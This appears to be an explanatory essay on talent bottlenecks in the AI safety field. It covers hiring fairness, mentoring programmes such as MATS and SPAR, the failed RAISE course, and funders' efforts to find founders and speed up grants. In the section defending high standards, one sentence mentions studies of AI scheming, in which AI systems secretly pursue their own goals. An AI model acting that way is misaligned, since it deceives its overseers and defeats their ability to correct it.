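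Luke Muehlhauser wrote that much of the success Coefficient Giving's AI teams had in creating new organisations came from finding founders outside their immediate networks. This counts against the idea that the field's largest funder backs only its friends. It also suggests that a funder with more time to search would find more capable founders it doesn't already know.

### Prestige from turning people away

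Some applicants suspect that organisations like being hard to get into. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought organisations were playing "status games" by advertising acceptance rates of 0.02%. The same commenter thought Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline to reject more people. The 0.02% figure can't be right for these jobs, since it would mean one hire per 5,000 applications and Coefficient Giving received a little over 1,500. Another commenter feared that people who insist on being in a "talent-dense" organisation, a phrase from the appeal, would set the bar too high out of vanity.

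Jobs and fellowships in the movement do carry prestige. Milan Griffes, who had spent two years at GiveWell, argued in 2019 that jobs in the movement provide things money can't easily buy, including social status, a sense of direction and membership of "a value-aligned, elite tribe" (Griffes, in *EA jobs provide scarce non-monetary goods*). Even as a junior employee, he noticed that people at parties gave him more room to talk. Someone who had joined the Centre for Effective Altruism five months earlier had noticed no such change. Low acceptance rates probably add to the prestige. Transformer compared the MATS admission rate with Harvard's, and Żurek compared fellowships in general with the Ivy League.

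But Griffes was explaining why so many people apply, not why employers reject them. He expected demand for the jobs to stay high even if they paid less, and took no position on whether that was good. On his account, hundreds of people could compete for a job at an organisation whose managers had no interest in prestige.

Fear of blame explains high standards better than vanity does. Hepburn thought reviewers tried harder to avoid accepting a bad candidate than to avoid rejecting a good one, because they had to be able to justify their hires. A cautious manager and a vain one would reject many of the same people, so we can't tell from rejection rates which kind the field has. Employers also lose something by leaving a job empty, especially a funder whose importance depends on how much it gives away. Of the four complaints, the charge of vanity has the least evidence.

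### Views, professions and regions left out

The most detailed outside study of the AI safety community began in 2022, when the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the community large sums of money. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Each activity strengthened the others. A student might join a reading group, get career advice from the same circle, take a job at an AI company and then read safety research on the forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two of the study's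 themes: the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that its members come to think alike.

Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. She contrasted this with fields that expect researchers to disclose who funds them. In the same conversation, Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study, complained of a strong recruitment effort that draws scientists and policy staff into one ideology. He and the rejected applicants who complain that they can't get in could both be right if the community welcomes anyone willing to learn its ideas but gives jobs and money mainly to those it trusts.

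The study shows how a community forms and keeps going, but it wasn't designed to show whether the people left out would have done good research. It also came from a fairly close-knit group. The editors had gathered papers that had been hard to publish elsewhere, and the authors reviewed one another's work. The editors thought, perhaps rightly, that earlier reviewers had been unwilling to see their own community criticised, and they deliberately made the new reviews supportive.

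*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also says that effective altruism has heavily influenced AI safety's direction. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruism's work on AI safety, tropical diseases and cultured meat, and found that it had contested ambitions to direct research and change what counts as expertise. AI safety also shares few authors with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. In one map of the two literatures, about 83% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field. But researchers in most fields work mainly with close colleagues, so that figure alone is weak evidence of exclusion.

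Academics were partly responsible for the separation too. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says most of them regarded alignment as "very fringe" until recently. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The safety community therefore had good reason to build its own institutions, but it has less reason to keep to them now that safety is a popular subject in computer science departments.

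A more specific complaint is that the people who fund AI policy work understand research better than politics and so favour research, leaving good policy proposals with nobody to promote them in Congress. The head of an advocacy group that several funders had turned down made this complaint in 2025, and counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams. Public profiles of the staff at five large funders showed nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism.

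A policy grantmaker gave Żurek three reasons for the pattern. Senior people are scarce, and moving one into grantmaking takes them away from other important work. Experienced outsiders don't always turn out well, and hiring someone young and giving them time to learn is usually the better choice, because qualities such as shared values and initiative don't depend on experience. And advocates learn less from experience than one might think, because they seldom find out which of their actions worked.

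The third reason also applies to grantmakers. If nobody can tell which advocacy worked, grantmakers can't easily learn it from their grants either, so their judgement of advocates deserves the same doubt. Advocates can still learn useful things without knowing the final result, such as which officials return calls and how a bill gets through a committee. Neither the critic nor the grantmaker was neutral, since the critic had lost funding and the grantmaker had entered the job early in their own career.

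Applicants outside rich countries complain that they are shut out because of where they live. One of Żurek's readers wrote in 2026 that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and that the very few open to everyone are for technical people. Ahmed thought that Americans rarely ask how non-Western societies approach AI. Part of this exclusion comes from practical and legal requirements rather than anyone's opinion of the applicants. Some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, policy staff usually have to live near the government they work on, and a multi-day, in-person work trial may require a visa. These requirements can keep out most of the world's able people before anyone reads their applications.

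### Why a young field might keep its standards high

Defenders of high standards argue that results in AI safety are hard to check. A weak paper does little harm in an established science because others can test it, but a confident, mistaken argument about how future AI systems will behave may mislead newcomers for years. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in the 2021 interviews that the hardest part of training is giving people a good understanding of AI and its dangers. They can most easily learn this from someone who already has it, because they can't question a text. If many of the people they learn from are confused, the confusion spreads just as easily.

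Hepburn thought the field missed good people, but he also worried that weaker researchers could pull the community down. If funders lowered the bar, he wanted them to keep these researchers somewhat apart, perhaps at home or in a separate office. He compared this to universities that reserve a floor of the library for graduate students. Separation would protect established researchers' concentration but deprive newcomers of the conversations they most need.

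Failed projects can hinder later ones. An official who has wasted an afternoon with a badly prepared AI safety group may refuse to meet the next one, however good it is. Outreach can backfire too. In 2021, a researcher called Janus warned that raising awareness of AI's dangers would attract more people to building AI than to making it safe, but also noted that so many people were already building it that a few more might make little difference.

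Shared aims matter most when a manager can't observe whether someone is acting on them. *Identifying Talent without Credentialing In EA*, which otherwise favours openness in hiring, notes that a PhD doesn't certify that a researcher will keep a dangerous finding secret when publishing it would help their career. An employer who has known the researcher for years has at least some evidence of whether they would. The same post suggests hiring many unproven people in the hope that a few succeed, but it warns that the start-up builder Rocket Internet got a terrible reputation by repeatedly laying off many recent recruits.

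Growth makes all of this harder because each experienced person has more newcomers to correct. An anonymous interviewee in 2021 thought the field was far too small to worry about that. The interviewee said that removing the worst 5% of alignment researchers would remove only about ten people, whereas $10 billion would pay for 166,666 years of work at $60,000 a year, and concluded that anyone able to understand the ideas and willing to try should get funding. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that the field could afford the salaries. The conclusion also requires that weak researchers do no harm and need no supervision, and the case for high standards depends on both assumptions being false.

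These arguments justify requiring knowledge, good judgement and discretion. They give weaker support for treating friendship as evidence of those qualities when a work sample or a reference from outside the field would do. Selecting people for shared aims makes a group less likely to include someone who would misuse a dangerous finding, but it also makes the members more likely to share the same mistakes. Transformer quotes researchers who compare recent studies of scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. They worry that a small, close-knit group of authors who already expect rogue behaviour may read too much into ambiguous results.

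Making work easier to check would reduce the need for trust. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would publish their materials and document their claims so that outsiders can challenge them. The code would help least with theoretical arguments and findings too dangerous to publish.

### How to tell a real shortage from unfair selection

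Employers can be right that there is a shortage of able people while critics are right that most able applicants get rejected. Suppose the employers in the invented example have 60 jobs to fill. They recognise eight of the ten able people with connections, but only nine of the 36 able strangers, because strangers don't know what to put on the application form. They hire 17 people and leave 43 jobs empty. Perfect assessment would fill another 29 jobs, but 14 would still be empty.

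Each of the four complaints predicts something that employers and funders could check.

| Complaint | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Only insiders can meet the standards | Outsiders who lack the expected background catch up within weeks of starting | They are still behind after a year |
| Employers hire their friends | Assessors who can't see names or referees choose more strangers, who then do well | They choose much the same people |
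| Employers want the prestige of rejecting people | They leave jobs empty although applicants passed every test of ability | They lower the bar when empty jobs do more harm |
| The field excludes certain views and regions | Projects that the main funders refused do well with money from elsewhere | Those projects do clearly worse |

An employer could run a fairly simple blind trial by having two groups of assessors score the same work tests, with one group seeing each applicant's name, referees and past programmes and the other seeing only the work. But hiding names doesn't help if the test itself favours insiders. Coefficient Giving told applicants that it valued writing in the analytical style central to its own investigations. An outsider with good judgement but a different style could lose marks even from an assessor who didn't know who they were.

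Employers could also compare how people performed after being hired. If applicants without connections in the field are held to a higher standard, those who narrowly got in should later do better than connected applicants who did. Economists test for discrimination in mortgage lending in a similar way, by checking whether borderline borrowers from one group default less often than those from another. In AI safety, the people judging performance shouldn't know how each person was recruited, since a manager who hired a friend may also rate that friend generously.

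One employer who hired researchers commented in 2019 that a reliable work test and interview let him choose fairly confidently without much regard to credentials. Others doubted that he could choose better than companies that rely on long track records. One reply was that researchers may be easier to test than executives, since a candidate can build a sample cost-effectiveness model in an afternoon but can't show in that time how well they would run an organisation.

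Funders could make their standards easier to check by writing them down. The critic of AI policy grantmakers had helped to allocate money for homelessness services using a scoring system that gave a housing programme up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised. Applicants could predict their scores, and anyone could dispute the weights. One AI safety grantmaker objected that advocates would arrange hundreds of pointless meetings if meetings earned points. That is a real danger, but a funder can keep the right to overrule the score as long as it explains why.

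The most practical test is to look at funders with looser criteria. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested letting many more people make very small grants, watching the results and giving the best of them larger budgets. BlueDot has made 1,276 small grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses part-time evaluators, so there is already a large sample of funding decisions made outside Coefficient Giving. The most useful cases would be projects that Coefficient Giving rejected and another funder then supported. As with fellows, a few excellent projects may be worth more than all the rest, so the comparison shouldn't rely on averages alone.

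## How training and funding programmes changed in response

Before 2019, people who wanted AI safety to grow mostly tried to attract and teach more researchers. Most of the programmes that have grown since then also try to make better use of the limited time of mentors, managers and grantmakers. The change began around when funders declined to fund RAISE, an online course.

### RAISE, a course for future researchers

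Toon Alfrink, who wrote the 2019 post about vetting, had by then worked on RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence) for about two years. According to LessWrong's *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, the project started from the belief that the field had only about 100 researchers and was "mostly talent-constrained". Alfrink knew clever people who wanted to do the research, and he thought they mainly lacked a good way to learn it.

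In *RAISE post-mortem*, Alfrink described what went wrong. More than 80 people volunteered to write material, but most didn't turn up consistently, so he started paying people instead. Donations covered about one low-paid full-time worker, and the project never had more than two months of funding in hand. Alfrink spent nearly all his time on overheads and had little left to review others' work. The work sped up after about a year, when the team moved to the EA Hotel, where they could live for free. The team then grew to about four full-time workers.

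RAISE tested the course in April 2019, after a funder gave it one month to do so, and found no benefit. The test was very unlikely to detect one, because few people took part, their results varied widely, and the team measured their knowledge only after the course. Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, attributed the project's closure to the test result. Alfrink gave more weight to a major AI safety research organisation ending its experimental funding and the Long-Term Future Fund rejecting a grant application.

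Alfrink asked what version of RAISE they would fund. They answered, roughly, that the aim was good but the course wasn't coming together well enough to justify more work. Another insider told him that the field needed to grow in quality more than quantity, because it already had a lot of poor research.

Oliver Habryka replied to Leong that the team seemed to have no experience of alignment research and to lack the technical background they were trying to teach, so he thought they had covered the obvious topics instead of the useful ones. Another reader doubted that a course could teach the most valuable skill, asking questions nobody had thought of. If Habryka was right, a good course needed help from experienced researchers, who were already in short supply.

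RAISE's team had counted 30 organisations working on AI safety, some of which didn't know about each other, and proposed a new plan to study what the field needed, advise grantmakers and help with recruitment. A grantmaker whose advice had apparently prompted the plan said the team had misunderstood it. The grantmaker had advised them to work out for themselves what would make AI go well, but they were proposing to tell other people what to do, which the grantmaker thought might be worse than the course. Someone else objected that nobody can quickly tell whether a newcomer's picture of AI risk is any good, so it would be safer to suggest a concrete short project. By June, Alfrink was tired and out of money, and RAISE stopped.

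He added a note in November 2021, when a Cambridge course called AGI Safety Fundamentals looked likely to succeed. Its organisers used existing readings, while RAISE had tried to write its own. This made the course far easier to produce and took up less of the experts' time, since they had already written the readings. He had expected the course's advantage to be more money or more senior staff.

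A safety researcher had also told Alfrink that he should have asked insiders for help, because an hour of the researcher's time was well spent if it doubled the value of someone's next 100 hours. Research fellowships are based on much the same calculation.

### MATS and its research managers

MATS also began as a side project. Some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Alexander Berger, quoted by Hazell, recalled that Coefficient Giving gave it $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows. Later cohorts had around 100, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announced its largest yet, with 120 fellows.

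RAISE had tried to put researchers' knowledge into a course, whereas at MATS researchers pass it on by supervising a project they care about. MATS staff do as much of the remaining work as they can. One research manager described the job as mostly project management and removing obstacles for fellows.

Suppose a mentor meets a fellow for an hour a week, and they spend 20 minutes of that on deadlines, computing problems and the fellow's working habits. If a research manager handles those matters, the mentor and fellow can spend 60 minutes on research instead of 40, a 50% increase that takes no more of the mentor's time.

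MATS can also recruit research managers from outside research. One senior research manager, profiled in MATS's *Bryce Woodworth*, had been a software engineer and productivity coach and had started local groups before joining. In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS counted most of its staff as Amplifiers.

One critic, replying to Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, thought the biggest problem at MATS was that almost none of its staff were great researchers, which made it hard for them to steer the programme. Research managers can replace a mentor's help with planning, but they can't easily tell whether the mentors have chosen important problems. MATS relies on outside advisers to judge that when it selects mentors, so the selection itself takes up some senior researchers' time.

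MATS has evidence that it has grown and that most of its alumni stay in the field, but much less about what fellows learn. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that fellows rated their understanding of the main alignment agendas 1.75 points higher on a ten-point scale at the end of the programme than at the start, though two rated it a point lower. A former participant suggested that the lower ratings might be accurate, because the programme had led them to concentrate on a few topics and read less about everything else. Supervised research may therefore teach people to do one kind of work well without giving them an overview of the field, which a course does better.

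The number of places hasn't kept up with demand. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3% of everyone who started an application in summer 2025. It also offers some fellows an extension of six months or more. This gives promising fellows some of the longer supervision that employers struggle to provide, but it also takes up the time of mentors who could have taken on someone new.

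### Part-time mentoring through SPAR

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, tries to find mentors a full-time fellowship might miss. It runs online and part-time for three months, and mentors choose to give 2 to 10 hours a week. Mentors typically need about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow.

SPAR has expanded quickly. *Apply now to SPAR* advertised 46 projects for spring 2025. There were more than 80 that autumn, and *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) advertised more than 130. The organisers expected to accept more than 200 people in the autumn round, or about 2.5 per project. At that rate, the spring 2026 round would have had room for around 325.

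SPAR may not save mentor time per trainee. A mentor who gives one project 2 to 10 hours a week for 13 weeks spends 26 to 130 hours on it, or 10 to 52 hours for each of 2.5 trainees, whereas Neel Nanda planned nine hours of meetings per fellow. But SPAR does add mentors. Someone who finishes MATS in August could supervise a SPAR project the following February, while the growth model assumed that trainees took four years to become mentors. Such a new mentor may be good at running experiments but a poor judge of which ones matter.

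SPAR also lets people enter AI safety without moving house. One applicant, yeedrag, spent nine hours on the application and interviews and needed no references. SPAR was unpaid, so it suits students and people with another income. Yeedrag got a place, then heavily rewrote their CV and applied to several more fellowships. SPAR doesn't seem to have published figures on what its participants do afterwards, so outsiders can't tell how many find work or apply for another programme.

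### Larger employers or more of them

The simplest advice for people who finish training is to join an organisation that already has managers. The critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* said that anyone who just wanted the field to grow should work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR Labs and help them recruit, because they could take in a great many people. The critic was arguing against valuing growth for its own sake, and thought that growth at many such organisations would do harm.

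In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued that the field needed more organisations at the time, though he agreed that joining an existing one is normally wiser than founding one. He had just started Apollo Research after taking part in MATS, and his own hiring round had attracted enough good applicants to staff several new organisations. He estimated that the field had 2 to 20 times as many able people as places for them, but said he had no solid method for this estimate.

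The range depends on how much supervision newcomers get. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one includes those who could contribute within six months with decent mentoring. For every 100 places, then, there would be 200 people who were nearly ready and another 1,800 who needed help first. New organisations could employ the first group fairly easily, but they would need to find mentors as well as money to employ the second.

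Hobbhahn answered that many capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good colleagues and computing power but little reason to teach newcomers. He thought new organisations would give more people a chance to learn to supervise, and that fairly junior people could often mentor already, especially if they had managed staff elsewhere. He also said a new group did not need an original research agenda, because it could repeat other people's experiments, extend their work or ask established organisations for projects they had no time to do.

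He also thought failure would do little harm, since many of the staff would otherwise not be working on AI safety and could look for another job in the field afterwards. This is more plausible for junior staff than for the organisation's leader. An experienced researcher who leaves a team to found an organisation stops supervising people there, so if the organisation fails after two years, the field has lost two years of that supervision.

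Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a one-year starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 a person, for a maximum of $1.5 million. But money was tight in 2023. Someone who followed the field closely reported that FAR was hiring only one research engineer for lack of funds, and that fewer than half of one MATS cohort had won grants for independent research. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said the funder would be excited to support new organisations but warned founders not to expect an easy time raising money.

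In November 2025, Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers more status than people who build organisations, and that some funders had deliberately slowed young organisations' growth. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. He estimated that the number of working researchers was growing by 25% a year, which would make the field only six times larger over that period. He acknowledged that he had an interest in this conclusion because he headed a training programme.

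Kidd's critic replied that growth attracts people who want the field's money and prestige. Programmes can reject these people, the critic argued, but they learn to look like good applicants or press for lower standards, which makes everyone harder to judge. Kidd said that MATS had raised its standard for four years without feeling much pressure from the people it rejected. The critic also expected many young founders to end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of two start-ups from the safety community that had done so, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. The critic offered to bet on how these organisations would look in five years.

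### Incubators and calls for founders

Incubators try to help more founders succeed by giving them money, advice and introductions. Halcyon Futures offers up to $500,000 to someone changing careers and up to $3 million to start a nonprofit. Halcyon's own totals, as reported by Manifund, are 30 new organisations and companies, 200 career changes and $500 million raised from later funders. BlueDot Impact runs a five-day Incubator Week and offers up to $200,000 to founders whose pitch it backs. The first 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from other sources.

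Money raised measures what other funders thought of a project, not what it achieved. Incubators also pick people who were already likely to found something, and neither organisation's figures show how many would have managed without it. A few large companies could account for most of Halcyon's $500 million.

By late 2025 the largest funder was itself looking for founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2025) wrote that most activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. His examples included policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave.

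In September 2026 Coefficient Giving turned this appeal into a programme with its own staff, *Project Tailwind*, which combines a public list of organisations the funder would like to exist with talent scouts, a reward for referring a successful founder, and pitch days. Its smallest awards, from $200,000 to $2 million, would cover the kind of group Hobbhahn had proposed three years earlier. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. Founders will have trouble telling whether they are succeeding, because a nonprofit has no rising revenue to guide it, as Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes. The programme is too new to have results.

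Coefficient Giving is also paying existing organisations to grow, which may create jobs sooner. It reports that its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that is roughly tripling its capacity. Both already have managers, but rapid growth may bring in more newcomers than those managers can absorb.

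### Spreading out the work of vetting

Regranting means giving individuals a budget to distribute as they see fit. A regrantor who knows an applicant's work can skip most of the 5 to 10 hours a stranger would need to assess it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses this method for its faster Speculation Grants. Manifund reports that about 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give, for a total of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began.

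These 40 people also do much of the first sorting for the fund's main rounds. An applicant who wins a Speculation Grant is guaranteed consideration, and more than 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had won one. Relying on what regrantors already know saves time, but it probably favours people they have met. The grants are also paid before anyone has checked the applicant more fully. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation because of a grantee's public statements, but it had already paid that person a Speculation Grant.

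Funders can save time on small grants by accepting more uncertainty about each one. BlueDot says that applying for one of its Rapid Grants, of up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes and that its staff decide in five days on average. Its larger Career Transition Grants take 45 minutes to apply for and 12 days to decide.

Those larger grants have replaced a Coefficient Giving programme. *Career development and transition funding* describes support for degrees, private study and unpaid internships, with a target of deciding within six weeks. BlueDot and Coefficient Giving began assessing applications together in May 2026, with Coefficient Giving making the final decisions, and BlueDot took over the programme on 4 September. This frees Coefficient Giving's staff to work on larger grants.

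One past recipient, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft who took a BlueDot course and then used a grant to study for a master's in machine learning. She now tests AI models at Britain's AI Security Institute. Another, Bryce Cai, estimated that his move into the field would have taken several months longer without the money. Coefficient Giving chose these examples, so they don't show how the typical recipient fared. BlueDot may judge some applicants better because it has taught them, but a newcomer it underrates could now lose both a course place and a grant.

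Public databases are meant to stop funders repeating each other's work. Brooks (2026), in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, proposed a public profile for every organisation and project seeking money, with comments from experienced reviewers. A new donor could see which projects several trusted people liked, and a reviewer without a job in grantmaking could build a record of good judgement. Brooks acknowledged that poor reviews might help harmful projects, that public criticism could hurt people and that applicants might treat the site as a popularity contest.

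The first round had $1 million to give in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. According to Manifund, it received 581 applications, of which reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the average grant of $30,303 would have cost about another $1.8 million. Unless reviewers endorsed projects too freely, this round was limited by money rather than by a shortage of good projects or people to assess them. Brooks had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but by November nobody had announced a second.

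### People who need little supervision

Some recruiters now look for experienced professionals, who need to learn about AI safety but already know how to work or manage. The organisers of an event called Praxis invited the most successful competitive debaters of the past decade to two days of talks, then helped those who were interested apply for jobs. One admirer wanted similar events for mathematicians and communications staff, followed by a BlueDot grant and an introduction to a co-founder. A sceptic replied that the difficulty of changing careers usefully filters out people who aren't committed, and that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt a bad strategy.

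Most training still prepares people for research. In 2025 a former participant in a pre-university fellowship counted more than 20 full-time programmes, of which only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. The former participant argued that the field therefore fills management and advocacy jobs with people chosen for their research talent, and turns away others who would have done those jobs better.

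An experienced employer disagreed about managers, saying he would rather hire a researcher and teach them to manage people than hire a manager who couldn't understand the research well enough to set priorities. That is a good reason to promote researchers to lead research teams, but a weak one for having them run finance, events or a press office. ML4Good's organisers had already accepted the criticism and started a governance version of their course for people who don't plan to do research.

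### Whether the exit got wider

| Limit | Response | Measured result | Known or likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | MATS and its research managers | Cohorts grew from 5 to 120 fellows; most alumni stay in the field | Staff who aren't researchers help steer the programme |
| Mentors | Part-time mentoring through SPAR | From 46 to over 130 projects in a year; no career data | Less experienced mentors, and another stage to apply for |
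| Jobs | Larger grants to existing employers | Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity | More reliance on one funder |
| Jobs | Incubators and calls for founders | Halcyon counts 30 new organisations; Tailwind has no results yet | Existing teams lose senior people |
| Vetting | Regranting | Speculation Grant budgets rose from $4 million to $20 million | Favours people regrantors know |
| Vetting | Small, fast grants | BlueDot decides in 5 to 12 days on average | One organisation both trains and funds newcomers |
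| Vetting | Public database and small-grant round | 33 of 581 applications funded | Applicants may play to the reviewers |
| Experienced staff | Workshops for professionals | None published | May admit less committed people |

Most of these results measure activity, such as places filled or money paid. They show that more people can now start training, but not that more can find lasting work. Fellowships could make such work easier to find if enough of their graduates created jobs for others.

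About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation. If ten out of 100 graduates do so in pairs, they start five organisations. If each grows to ten staff, that makes 50 jobs, including the founders' own, or 30 if two of the five fail. On these rough assumptions, a fellowship's graduates create a substantial share of the jobs they need, but not all of them, and new organisations often prefer to hire someone more experienced.

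Part of the queue seems only to have moved. About a fifth of the fellows in Christopher Clay's sample had done more than one fellowship. One adviser suggests that newcomers take an introductory course, apply for a competitive paid fellowship and, if rejected, do an unpaid one such as SPAR before trying the paid ones again. Someone who follows this route may learn a lot at each stage but still finish several programmes before getting a job. SPAR nearly tripled its projects in a year, while Kidd estimates that the number of working researchers grew by a quarter.

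### How much the argument changed

The shortage of grantmakers influenced some responses. Brooks cited Hazell's post about it when explaining why the field needed a public database. Coefficient Giving says it shortened its investigations partly so that each grantmaker could handle more grants, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

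The link is weaker for training. MATS's founders followed the older "talent gap" argument and wanted to prepare software engineers for a field that seemed short of people. Their programme happened to use mentors' time well, and it grew as money and applicants arrived. Alfrink's course failed for reasons largely unrelated to his post on vetting, and its successor did better because it was easier to produce.

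Increased funding probably did more than published arguments to bring about support for new organisations. Hobbhahn argued for them in 2023, when funds were short, and Project Tailwind opened three years later. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It attributed the increase to the speed of AI progress and the prospect of new donors. With that much to spend, it would have needed more founders and quicker decisions even if nobody had written about bottlenecks, though the earlier posts suggested what to try.
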